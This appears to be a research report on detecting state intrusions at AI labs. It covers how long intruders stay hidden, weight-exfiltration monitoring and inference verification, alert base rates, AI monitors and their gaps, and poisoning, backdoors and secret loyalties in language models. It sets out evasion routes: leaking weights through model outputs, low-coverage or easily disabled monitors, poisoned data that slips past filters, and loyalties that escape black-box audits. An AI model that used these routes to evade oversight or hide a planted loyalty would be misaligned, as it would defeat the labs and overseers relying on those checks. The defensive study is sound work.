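### What is different about an AI lab

Several features of a leading AI company should affect how long an intruder stays hidden, but nobody has measured these effects at such a company. Some are supported by observed cases, and the rest only by judgement.

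The strongest reason to expect a longer dwell time is that states would give these companies high priority. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) argued that the most advanced state hackers can break into almost any target, but that doing so is expensive. Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team and was then running the research group Palisade, noted that a software flaw unknown to its maker can cost millions of dollars to find and may become useless once a victim notices it. It is fairly safe to assume that a state would save such flaws for targets it valued highly.

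Suppliers give an intruder more places to hide. Ladish's example is the F-35 fighter, whose plans Chinese hackers stole partly by starting with the less secure companies on the project. AI companies also depend on many outside firms. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 71 Cyberattacks and Datacenter Moratorium Bill* reports that hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. The theft shows that suppliers are exposed, but not how much longer an intruder could stay hidden by going through one.

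Rapid growth probably lengthens dwell time, since new staff and systems make it harder to know what is normal. But it can also bring in money to hire more defenders. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. Even with more defenders, a company may not fix the flaws they find. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* mentions a security flaw at OpenAI that, according to a former researcher, the company left unaddressed after someone reported it on an internal channel.

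Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt any that was detected until the products missed it. This weakens any defence that relies on recognising known malware, though it matters less for detecting groups such as Volt Typhoon, which used hardly any. The same report describes criminals who used AI to go from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. AI may therefore do less to lengthen an intruder's stay than to reduce the time an intruder needs.

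Mandiant's 122-day median probably reflects little of either effect. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

Large weight files and a small number of storage sites should shorten dwell time, but only once the group starts copying weights.

Money should help more generally. The closest thing to a measured effect is the shorter median dwell time among Sophos' monitored customers, which is weak evidence about a state inside an AI company. On AI-assisted defence, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* states that automation has let security teams spot threats more quickly and accurately. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many days it saves.

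These factors suggest that the time intruders stay hidden would vary more than in Mandiant's cases. A well-funded lab should catch careless intruders sooner than most victims do, but a state's best hackers, working on a target their government cares about, could stay hidden considerably longer than the typical spy. Giving each factor a percentage and multiplying them together would produce an estimate that looks far more precise than the evidence.

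### Published estimates

There are few published estimates, and they measure different things. The most specific are in *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. Dean expected that if China stole the weights of a leading American model in early 2027, the US government would find out within a month. That month starts with the theft, so it excludes any time the hackers had already spent in the company's network. The government might also learn of the theft from its own spies in China, in which case the estimate would be little evidence of how well the company monitors its network.

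Dean expected human spies to stay hidden much longer. The forecast assumes that about five of the leading American company's roughly 1,000 employees (0.5%) were compromised in 2024, a rate based loosely on the Manhattan Project, and that one spy remains in place until August 2027. If that spy were one of the original five, the dwell time would be more than two and a half years. The two estimates are compatible because a spy passing on research secrets is much harder to notice than one passing on a file of weights.

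Brown and colleagues also looked at theft in progress, but were much less optimistic about detection. In their model, a group that has already reached the weights and is sending them out faces a 0.1% chance of detection per day, or about 3% over a month. They chose such a low value because they expected attackers to adjust their activity to avoid detection, and they called the estimate "highly situational". They also acknowledged that their model does not raise the chance of detection when the attacker becomes more active, which is a serious omission for a theft on this scale.

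Ladish gave no duration, but said that most attacks by states are never detected. The evidence was that most targets on leaked US National Security Agency lists never appear in public disclosures. Some victims may have discovered the attacks and kept quiet, so the share that went undetected could be lower than the share that went undisclosed.

Experts disagree just as widely about whether any defence can keep such attackers out. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* quotes RAND's finding that some of the people it consulted thought the level 3 measures would be enough against every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation.

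### Three illustrative scenarios

The three scenarios below use the same method as the example of careless and careful intruders. Each divides state intrusions at an AI lab into an easy-to-detect group and a hard-to-detect group, with a constant hazard rate for each. The inputs are illustrations, not forecasts, and the scenarios have no probabilities attached.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
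| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Share of intrusions that are hard to detect | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Median for hard-to-detect intrusions | 122 days | 400 days | 800 days |
| Median for the others | 14 days | 50 days | 122 days |
| *Results* | | | |
| Overall median | 20 days | 120 days | 560 days |
| Still hidden after a year | 3% | 27% | 61% |
| Still hidden after two years | Under 1% | 14% | 43% |
| Mean dwell time | 59 days | 325 days | 959 days |

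In the low scenario, the lab monitors itself well and acts on what it finds. Most intrusions last about as long as Mandiant's typical case, and the difficult ones about as long as its typical espionage case.

The central scenario has almost the same overall median as Mandiant's espionage cases, but more very long intrusions than a constant hazard rate would produce, so 27% last more than a year rather than 13%. The 400-day median for the difficult half corresponds to a mean of 577 days, which is well above the BRICKSTORM average to allow for expired logs and intrusions that nobody has found. Using the BRICKSTORM average without this adjustment would reduce the 27% to 20%.

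In the high scenario, the 26-month intrusion that Whitsell and colleagues found at a medical research institution is typical of skilled groups, and most groups targeting a lab are skilled. Under these assumptions, 16% of intrusions would last more than five years. Google Cloud has reported that some state groups do stay hidden that long, but only 0.2% of Mandiant's 2025 cases lasted more than five years, which makes the scenario look pessimistic. This figure doesn't rule the scenario out, because most of those cases were not espionage and the data exclude intrusions that are still undiscovered.

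### How many models an intruder would see

For a lab, it may be more useful to count models than days. Suppose the lab releases a major model every four months. The average number released while an intruder is hidden is the mean dwell time divided by the time between releases:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| During an intrusion of median length | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Average over all intrusions | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.9 |

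In the central scenario, the typical intruder is present for one model release, but the average is nearly three releases because a minority stay for many. The average is a better guide to total losses because each long intrusion exposes several models.

These numbers could overstate how many models were stolen, because they count from the intruder's first access to the network. An intruder may take months to get from an office network to the weights, or may never reach them. The numbers are also too low in other ways, because they leave out models that were already on the network when the intruder arrived and models that the lab trains but does not release. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of these unreleased models is the real risk to the United States. An intruder may also steal a checkpoint months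 before the lab releases the model.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the central scenario and changes one assumption at a time. The first three rows take their ranges from the low and high scenarios.

| Assumption | Range tried | Still hidden after a year | Average releases exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for hard-to-detect intrusions | 122 to 800 days | 7% to 37% | 1.0 to 5.0 |
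| Share that are hard to detect | 25% to 80% | 14% to 43% | 1.6 to 3.9 |
| Median for the others | 14 to 122 days | 27% to 33% | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Time between releases | Eight to two months | 27% | 1.3 to 5.3 |
| Share that nobody ever detects | 0% to 60% | 27% to 71% | 2.7 to unknown |

Catching the easy intrusions sooner would barely change the chance that an intrusion lasts a year. If the lab cut their median duration from 50 days to 14, that chance would stay at about 27%, because hardly any of them last a year even with the 50-day median. A lab could therefore report a much better median without being much safer from a patient state.

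The length of the difficult intrusions matters far more. Raising their median length from 122 to 800 days multiplies the average number of exposed releases by five but only doubles the median across all intrusions, from 76 to 151 days. The time between releases has a similarly large effect on the number exposed, but a lab knows its own release schedule and doesn't have to estimate it.

The one-year figure is most sensitive to the share of intrusions that nobody ever detects. All three scenarios set this share to zero, which assumes that every intruder is eventually found. If Ladish is right that most state attacks are never detected, 60% might be a reasonable figure to try, and it would raise the chance of staying hidden for a year from 27% to 71%. The number of exposed releases would then have no clear upper limit, because it would depend on when the group chose to leave or accidentally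 lost access.

Data on detected intrusions cannot show what share of intrusions go undetected, however many cases investigators add. A lab could learn something about the share it misses from unannounced break-in tests, provided the testers stayed for months. Testers may be less skilled than a state's best hackers, so the result would be a minimum. A lab that missed six testers out of ten would have good reason to distrust the low scenario.

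## Noticing the theft of weights

A hacker working from abroad has to read the weight file, move it through the lab's network and send it out of the country, and each step can leave a record.

### Following a weight file to the border

| Stage | What the lab can record | What can hide a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Which account and machine read the file, and how much of it | Machines that serve customers read the same file whenever they start |
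| Encryption keys | Every request for the key that unlocks the file | Requests from an account that often makes them |
| Transfer inside the network | Large flows between machines that rarely exchange data | Routine copying between data centres |
| A machine used as a stopover | New large files, unexplained use of disks and processors | A machine that cannot run monitoring software |
| Network border | Volume, destination and length of each connection | Ordinary traffic to customers and cloud services |
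| Outside the lab | The stolen model in use, or intelligence about it | A thief who keeps the model private |

Reads from storage are too common to be suspicious in themselves, but a read by an unfamiliar account or machine is more suspicious. If a second person has to approve access, the lab can also compare the reads with the approvals and investigate any read without one.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* lists several controls further along the exfiltration path. Cloud settings stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and its systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials. Blocked attempts can also serve as alarms, because honest staff should seldom trigger these controls. According to rud.is, Anthropic listed ten controls in August but withheld its caveats on six, without saying which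 six. Outsiders therefore cannot tell where the weak points are.

Backups need the same attention as the working copies. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out that a thief who has copied an encrypted backup needs only a small key from the main systems to unlock it. The key is too small for any limit on data volume to catch, so the lab has to log requests for keys as carefully as reads of the weights.

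### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Anthropic announced such limits in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), as part of a set of measures against non-state attackers.

Moving one terabyte (10^12 bytes) in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) requires a transfer rate of about 116 kilobytes a second. Compressing the file tenfold cuts either the time or the rate to a tenth.

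| Data to move | In 1 day | In 10 days | In 100 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 11.6 MB/s | 1.16 MB/s | 116 KB/s | 32 KB/s |
| 1 terabyte, compressed tenfold | 1.16 MB/s | 116 KB/s | 11.6 KB/s | 3.2 KB/s |

At 116 kilobytes a second, the transfer would use less than a fifth of the bandwidth of one high-definition video stream. Nobody would notice it from volume alone in an office full of video calls. An egress limit is useful only around a smaller zone that holds the weights and needs to send out little data.

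Compression further reduces the time a defender has to notice a theft. Brown and colleagues found that weights can shrink at least 16-fold with little loss if the thief repairs the model afterwards. A limit designed to make a theft take 100 days would then make it take only about six. Their main test used a model far smaller than a frontier one, and they saw signs that larger models compress even better. They also trained a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3–10% harder to compress. A lab should therefore base its limit on the compressed size of the weights.

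The lab cannot set the limit on outgoing data below what its customers need. Brown and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million daily users, each receiving ten pages of text, sends out about 3 terabytes a day. This legitimate text alone is nearly the size of the model weights, which they assume to be 3.6 terabytes. One picture per user raises the daily total to about 150 terabytes, and half an hour of speech raises it to about 3,000. They suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that send finished pictures and sound to users, so that the model's machines need to send out little more than text.

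A slower theft helps the defender only if somebody has a fair chance of noticing it each day. At the 0.57% daily chance implied by Mandiant's espionage median, the lab would catch a 100-day transfer 43% of the time and a 10-day transfer less than 6% of the time. If monitoring the border raised the daily chance to 10%, the lab would catch the 10-day transfer 65% of the time and the 100-day transfer almost always.

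### Recomputing the model's answers

An intruder who controls a machine running the model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to customers by altering the model's choice of words. Inference verification checks for this by recomputing a sample of the answers on a separate, trusted machine and comparing them with what customers received.

The check relies on how language models choose words. For each position in an answer, the model gives every possible token a probability, then picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. A second machine with the same weights, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens.

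In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, a gateway between the model and its customers logs each prompt, answer and seed. A verification server draws a random sample from the log and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position. It can check all the positions in an answer at once, which takes much less compute than generating the answer did. Security staff then investigate any large discrepancies.

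Even uncompromised machines sometimes produce different results, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper by Karvonen and colleagues, therefore treats verification as a test of whether a mismatch comes from harmless numerical noise or from a departure from the agreed way of running the model. A departure could also be caused by a software bug rather than theft, so the same check has some value for engineers even when no one is trying to steal the weights.

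Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they calculated that a thief who stayed within the range of harmless noise could use less than 0.5% of the output to carry data, which would slow the theft more than 200-fold. With a 1-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, the theft would take over 200 days instead of about one. This estimate uses the most data a thief could send under the paper's assumptions, so a real theft would probably be slower. But compressing the weights tenfold would cut the 200 days to 20.

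The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its summary but as 0.01% in its list of contributions. Both figures are the share of harmless tokens wrongly flagged, and an answer may have hundreds of tokens. If errors were independent, a harmless 500-token answer would have a 5% chance of containing at least one false flag at a rate of 0.01%, and a 99% chance at a rate of 1%.

Rinberg and colleagues left each lab to decide how to combine flags into an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the most obvious rule, which raises an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. On each of the four models tested, the rule raised a false alarm on at least 98% of harmless streams of 250 answers. It also missed the simpler of the two simulated thefts every time.

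The paper's own method adds up evidence across answers. It first measures how often harmless answers contain mismatches of different sizes, then raises an alarm only when the excess over that rate is very unlikely to be chance. If the traffic and machines do not change, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitor runs. The method raised no alarms on the harmless streams and caught the simpler theft in every stream that contained it, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model.

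The method did less well against a thief who knew the seed. At the highest leak rate tested, it caught every stream on two of the models but at most 1.7% of streams on the other two. Labs therefore have good reason to keep the seed away from the machine that runs the model. The fastest leak that mostly escaped detection carried 0.046 bits per token. At that rate, leaking one terabyte would take about 170 trillion tokens, but leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take fewer than 3,000. The method can make bulk theft very slow without protecting small secrets, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge.

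Both methods require that the verification server is free of intruders, the log is complete, and nobody can predict which answers the server will check. The method from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also requires a period when the lab knows its machines are clean, so that the lab can measure the harmless noise. If an intruder has already been inside for a year, the lab may measure the theft as part of that noise. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the check on code from before a known intrusion, which works if the lab has dated the intrusion correctly.

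Even a perfect check would cover only the answers sent to customers, so it would not stop a developer with valid credentials from copying a checkpoint to outside storage.

### Why most alerts are false

Because theft is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a lab records 10 million events, of which 10 are part of a theft, and its monitor flags 90% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 9 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,100 is real. If all the events came from a single day and each alert took ten minutes to check, the lab would need more than 200 analysts.

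| Change to the example | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Detect all the malicious events | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 110 |
| Require two independent alerts | 8 | 10 | Nearly 1 in 2 |
| Watch only 10,000 events that include all 10 malicious ones | 9 | 10 | Nearly 1 in 2 |

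Better detection hardly helps, because harmless events cause the false alerts. Requiring two alerts helps enormously in theory, but two monitors are often wrong about the same events. For example, an engineer moving a model to a new data centre would set off both storage and network alarms. Narrowing what the lab watches is more dependable, and this suits weights because so few systems hold them.

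Anthropic says that in February 2026 an AI monitor for its own AI coding agents flagged about 10,000 items a week. Another model removed common false alarms, a third summarised what was left, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By August, rud.is reports, the number of cases sent for human review had risen to about 50 a week. These monitors look for misbehaving AI agents rather than human intruders, but security teams also have too few people to read every alert.

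The shortage makes some standard advice hard to follow. Kutscher urges companies to treat routine malware alerts as signs of a serious intrusion, because in 2025 criminals who broke into a network passed their access to a second group after a median of 22 seconds. A company with 10,000 false alerts a day cannot treat each one as a serious intrusion.

### Decoys, edge devices and old logs

A decoy is a file that looks valuable but nobody needs, such as a fake checkpoint with a convincing name. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to open it, so it avoids most of the base-rate problem. Suppose, for illustration, that curious staff and backup software open a decoy twice a year and an intruder opens it once in ten years. The lab would have about two alerts a year to check, and about one in 21 would come from an intruder.

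Spies have fallen for decoys before. In 1987 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, planted fake military documents to keep a hacker connected long enough to trace. The hacker was selling material to the KGB. Stoll already knew about the intrusion, so the case is stronger evidence that spies take bait than that bait can expose an unnoticed intrusion. Decoys would work best against a newcomer, because an insider, or a hacker who has read the lab's internal messages for months, may know which checkpoint is real.

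Labs could also collect telemetry from edge devices, many of which lack monitoring software and have so little storage that investigators may find few traces of an intrusion afterwards. Kutscher recommends sending the devices' logs to central, long-term storage. A lab can also watch a device's traffic from neighbouring equipment, since it would be very unusual for a VPN gateway to start reading from a weight store. Kutscher adds that spies have collected passwords using the devices' built-in tools for recording traffic. Switching on such a tool should be rare enough to deserve its own alert. The evidence that this telemetry would shorten an intrusion is indirect and comes mostly from how long BRICKSTORM lasted on devices that lacked it.

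If BRICKSTORM's average of 393 days before detection is typical and the chance of detection is the same every day, 80% of intrusions would go undetected for longer than the 90 days that logs are usually kept, and 16% would outlast two years of logs. Records of connections, without their contents, are fairly cheap to store. At 100 bytes each, records of 10 million connections a day would take up about 365 gigabytes in a year.

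A lab can search old logs for signs of an earlier intrusion when a clue arrives from elsewhere, but the logs do not raise an alarm by themselves. When FireEye revealed the SolarWinds backdoor in December 2020, a customer with 90 days of logs could look back only to mid-September, although the hackers had begun inserting the backdoor in February. The lab also has to store its logs where an intruder cannot delete them.

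### Threat hunting and AI monitors

Threat hunting means searching for intruders without waiting for an alert, as some of Mandiant's customers did when they found BRICKSTORM in their backups. Looking for odd behaviour works better than looking for known files, because skilled groups can change their malware for each victim. Kutscher's examples of such behaviour include bulk requests to online services and unauthorised access to edge devices.

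Repeated hunts shorten an intrusion more when they differ from one another. If each quarterly hunt had an independent 25% chance of finding an intruder, four hunts would have a 68% chance. But if all four relied on the same logs, they would all miss an intruder on a machine those logs didn't cover. A hunt can also fail when the records are complete, as when Anthropic's first search of its hacking-test transcripts missed an incident that was in its own files.

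AI systems could help with both hunting and alerts, because they can read far more than people can. In the base-rate example, suppose an AI system dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the real ones. Analysts would check about 110 alerts instead of 10,000, and roughly one in 13 would be real.

Tests of Anthropic's agent monitor suggest that such accuracy is possible for some tasks. According to Anthropic, the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks and all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include harmful actions. None of these examples came from an intruder who had studied the monitor. A METR staff member who spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring in February and March 2026 found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

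A monitor's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. rud.is reports that by August one of Anthropic's monitors read all of certain agent traffic, but another read only 0.2% of a different category. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all happened in that second category. If the monitor picks requests at random, it has an 18% chance of reading at least one of an agent's 100 requests. A monitor for weight theft should therefore read every request that touches the weights, which is practical if few systems hold them. Anthropic also acknowledged that its monitoring could be switched off in simple ways.

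### Discovery from outside

Labs may also learn of a theft from someone else. A security company could come across the intruder while working for another victim, as happened in the NXP case. An insider's acquaintance could send a tip, like the one that exposed the contractors misusing Anthropic's models.

Intelligence agencies have different evidence, because they can watch the thief. In September 2026 an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that had copied abilities from American models on a large scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). They used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and does not require the weights. The advisory shows that the agencies follow Chinese AI developers closely and are willing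 to warn American ones. It came almost two years after the copying began, though the agencies may have told the victims privately much sooner.

If a thief makes a stolen model public, someone may recognise it. After an anonymous user posted a leaked Mistral model under another name in January 2024, other users suspected from its behaviour that it was Mistral's, and the company's chief executive soon confirmed it. Distillation makes this kind of recognition less reliable, because a model that answers much like Claude might be a stolen copy or might have been trained on millions of Claude's answers.

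A watermark in the weights would be stronger proof. Brown and colleagues altered some of a model's weights very slightly to encode a 128-bit message, long enough to record where and when the lab made that copy. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second, and the message survived a modest amount of further training. They did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. If each data centre held a differently marked copy, the message would show where the theft happened and the earliest date it could have happened, even if the logs had expired. But the lab would need the stolen weights to read the message, because it can't be recovered from the model's answers.

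A state could run stolen weights in its own data centres for its intelligence analysts, weapons designers or AI researchers, and would have little need to publish the weights or let outsiders query the model. If it did neither, the victim would have no outputs to compare with those of its own model or to check for a watermark.

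## Finding tampering in training data and trained models

Unlike stolen weights, a model that an intruder has tampered with stays in the lab, usually along with its training data. The lab can therefore look for tampering even if it never noticed the intruder. Its chance of finding any depends largely on how often the tampering has visible effects.

### What ordinary tests would reveal

| Tampering | How the model behaves | Visibility in ordinary tests |
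|---|---|---|
| Lowered performance | Worse or slower at its work | High: benchmark scores fall |
| Broad bias | Slants its answers on some subject | Fairly high: repeated questions on the subject bring it out |
| Triggered backdoor | Normally, until a chosen phrase or situation appears | Low: testers would have to hit on the trigger |
| Secret loyalty | Serves the attacker's interests when it can | Low if the loyalty rarely shows, higher if it shows often |

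Political bias is harder to judge than to find, because people disagree about which answers are neutral. A small loss of performance could also be mistaken for the result of an experiment that went badly.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a model as having a secret loyalty if it covertly advances the interests of a particular person, company or state (the principal), with or without a trigger. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, sorts loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses its actions. A model with a very narrow loyalty, such as one that inserts a particular flaw when it sees a password, is much the same as a backdoored model. A model with a very broad loyalty would look for chances to help its principal in every conversation. Researchers have built narrow versions, but it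 is an open question whether current methods could produce a broad one.

### Public data and private data

At least one outsider has poisoned a lab's pre-training data through the public web. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this gave users a way around the model's safety rules. Network monitoring could not have caught Pliny because he never entered DeepSeek's network.

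Outsiders normally can't access private post-training data, but some labs also train on users' conversations and ratings, which outsiders can influence. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that labs vet private data less strictly than web data because the labs expect attacks to come from the web.

An attacker may need very few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data to make it write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text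 as the smallest.

For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If documents in that dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, it would contain about 260 million of them. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result in post-training. When they taught existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

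These backdoors were simple, and frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the safety training that follows. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The experiments therefore show that planting a backdoor takes little effort, but not that it would still work when customers use the model.

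### Filtering the data

Labs can have software or another AI model read the training data and remove anything suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works against poisoned data that looks harmless. The examples looked like short, ordinary answers to ordinary questions, but they made a model favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, without visibly mentioning it.

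One of the 11 defences tested was an AI filter that was given information on the favoured subject, how the attack worked and which model had written the data. It flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The same kind of filter caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, so the low detection rate was not simply due to a bad filter.

After this filtering, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan as its favourite 64% of the time, compared with 80% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data instead. Having another model reword every answer lowered the rate to 60%. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, rewording lowered the rate from 78% to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call such reductions marginal, which seems to understate the effect on the smaller model.

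The result also depends on how the researchers made the data. They had already used the same AI model, GPT-5.1-mini, to discard every example in which it could detect the favoured subject, so the filter was searching data that had already passed a similar check. A real attacker would need a good idea of which filter the lab uses to do the same.

This attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. Success depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. In most of the tests, every example was poisoned. Souly and colleagues needed only a few hundred poisoned documents, but these contained long stretches of gibberish, which a filter would probably notice. Neither experiment used a tiny amount of poison that also looked innocent. An intruder or a corrupt supplier could replace a large part of a small private dataset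 much more easily than an outsider could.

Filters did better against more openly harmful data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with up to 32 billion parameters to encourage violence or sabotage that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views favourable to that politician. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate random samples of 100 training conversations.

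| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Given the highest rating for concern | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The top rating caught between a third and a half of the poisoned data, though the samples were tiny. That would be good enough for a private dataset, where finding one bad conversation can start an investigation. It would work much worse on web data. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of 260 million clean documents, the 250 poisoned ones would be mixed in with 260,000 false alarms.

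### Checkpoints and loss curves

Besides saving checkpoints, labs record the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, throughout training. Crude changes to the weights stand out in these records. Banerjee and Aarne note that setting weights to zero leaves the zeros behind, while adding random noise makes the loss jump. (Against a complete swap of one checkpoint for another, they recommend digital signatures.)

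Poisoned data is much harder to see this way. A few hundred documents among hundreds of millions would barely change the loss. Lamerton and Roger trained their main loyal models to stay close to the originals, as a careful attacker presumably would. On ordinary conversations, the models' predictions differed from the originals' by less than 0.006 nats.

Comparing what happens inside two checkpoints is more promising. In a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, an AI agent compared a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) before and after narrow extra training. The agent identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. But real post-training changes a model in many legitimate ways at once, and the comparison needs an earlier checkpoint that the lab knows is clean.

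### Questioning the model

Black-box tests use only the model's answers. Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors increasing amounts of information and tried five methods of exposing the loyal models, collecting 30 responses from each model for each method.

| What the auditors knew | Best detection rate for any method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
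| The above, and when this loyalty activates | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and whom this one serves | 17% |

The loyalty was active throughout, appearing about 70% of the time in suitable test conversations. But each test had only 30 responses, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

Knowing the principal helped more than knowing the trigger conditions, which is good for labs because there are few likely principals. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and AI executives, plus 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every insider with access to training is included. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each candidate under each plausible condition, but think an exhaustive search would cost too much. Testing 25 candidates under 1,000 conditions, with 20 conversations for each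 pair, would take 500,000 conversations. That looks affordable for a company like Anthropic, which has scanned hundreds of millions of transcripts.

Cost may not be the main obstacle to detection. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned data with clean data, the models still showed the loyalty in more than half of suitable test conversations. But it appeared in only 3 of 300 conversations run by an automated auditor, all of them when the auditor knew both the principal and the condition. There were also false alarms. When the auditor had the same information, the untampered version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time.

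In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in then-current models. Later experiments make that doubtful for narrow loyalties, but it is still plausible for behaviour that shows all the time. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models whose preference needed no trigger, an AI judge flagged something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The judge did much worse when the preference needed a trigger.

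### Looking inside the model

A lab has its own weights, so it can use tools that an outside customer cannot. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for triggers without knowing the trigger or its effect. It relies on three patterns in backdoored models. They tend to reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples, they process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and they often respond to an inexact copy of the trigger. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out recurring phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects.

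The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoors produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that had learned to write insecure code. These are good results, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well when a trigger leads to varied responses. If a model's loyalty had no fixed trigger phrase, the scanner would have no trigger to reconstruct.

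The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of such memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Their method starts with a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs thousands of other prompts through both models and reads the ones on which the models differ most.

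Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on a set of models that included eight with backdoors. They scored the ranking of prompts from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the backdoor-related prompts came first. The method scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. It also withstood an attacker who knew about it and trained the backdoored model to resemble the public one, because hiding the difference weakened the backdoor.

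An auditor still has to recognise the pattern in the top prompts, and the score doesn't measure how often that happens. The researchers also deliberately included test prompts on subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but that argument is more convincing for a backdoor about Harry Potter than for one that responds to a random password.

Other tools recognise a backdoor only while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that used activations to distinguish imminent misbehaviour from normal behaviour, scoring above 99% (random guessing would score 50%). In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) separated prompts with triggers from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but they knew the triggers in advance.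 A lab could run such classifiers on a model in service, where they might catch the attacker's first use of the backdoor, but they would find nothing in tests where the trigger never appears.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

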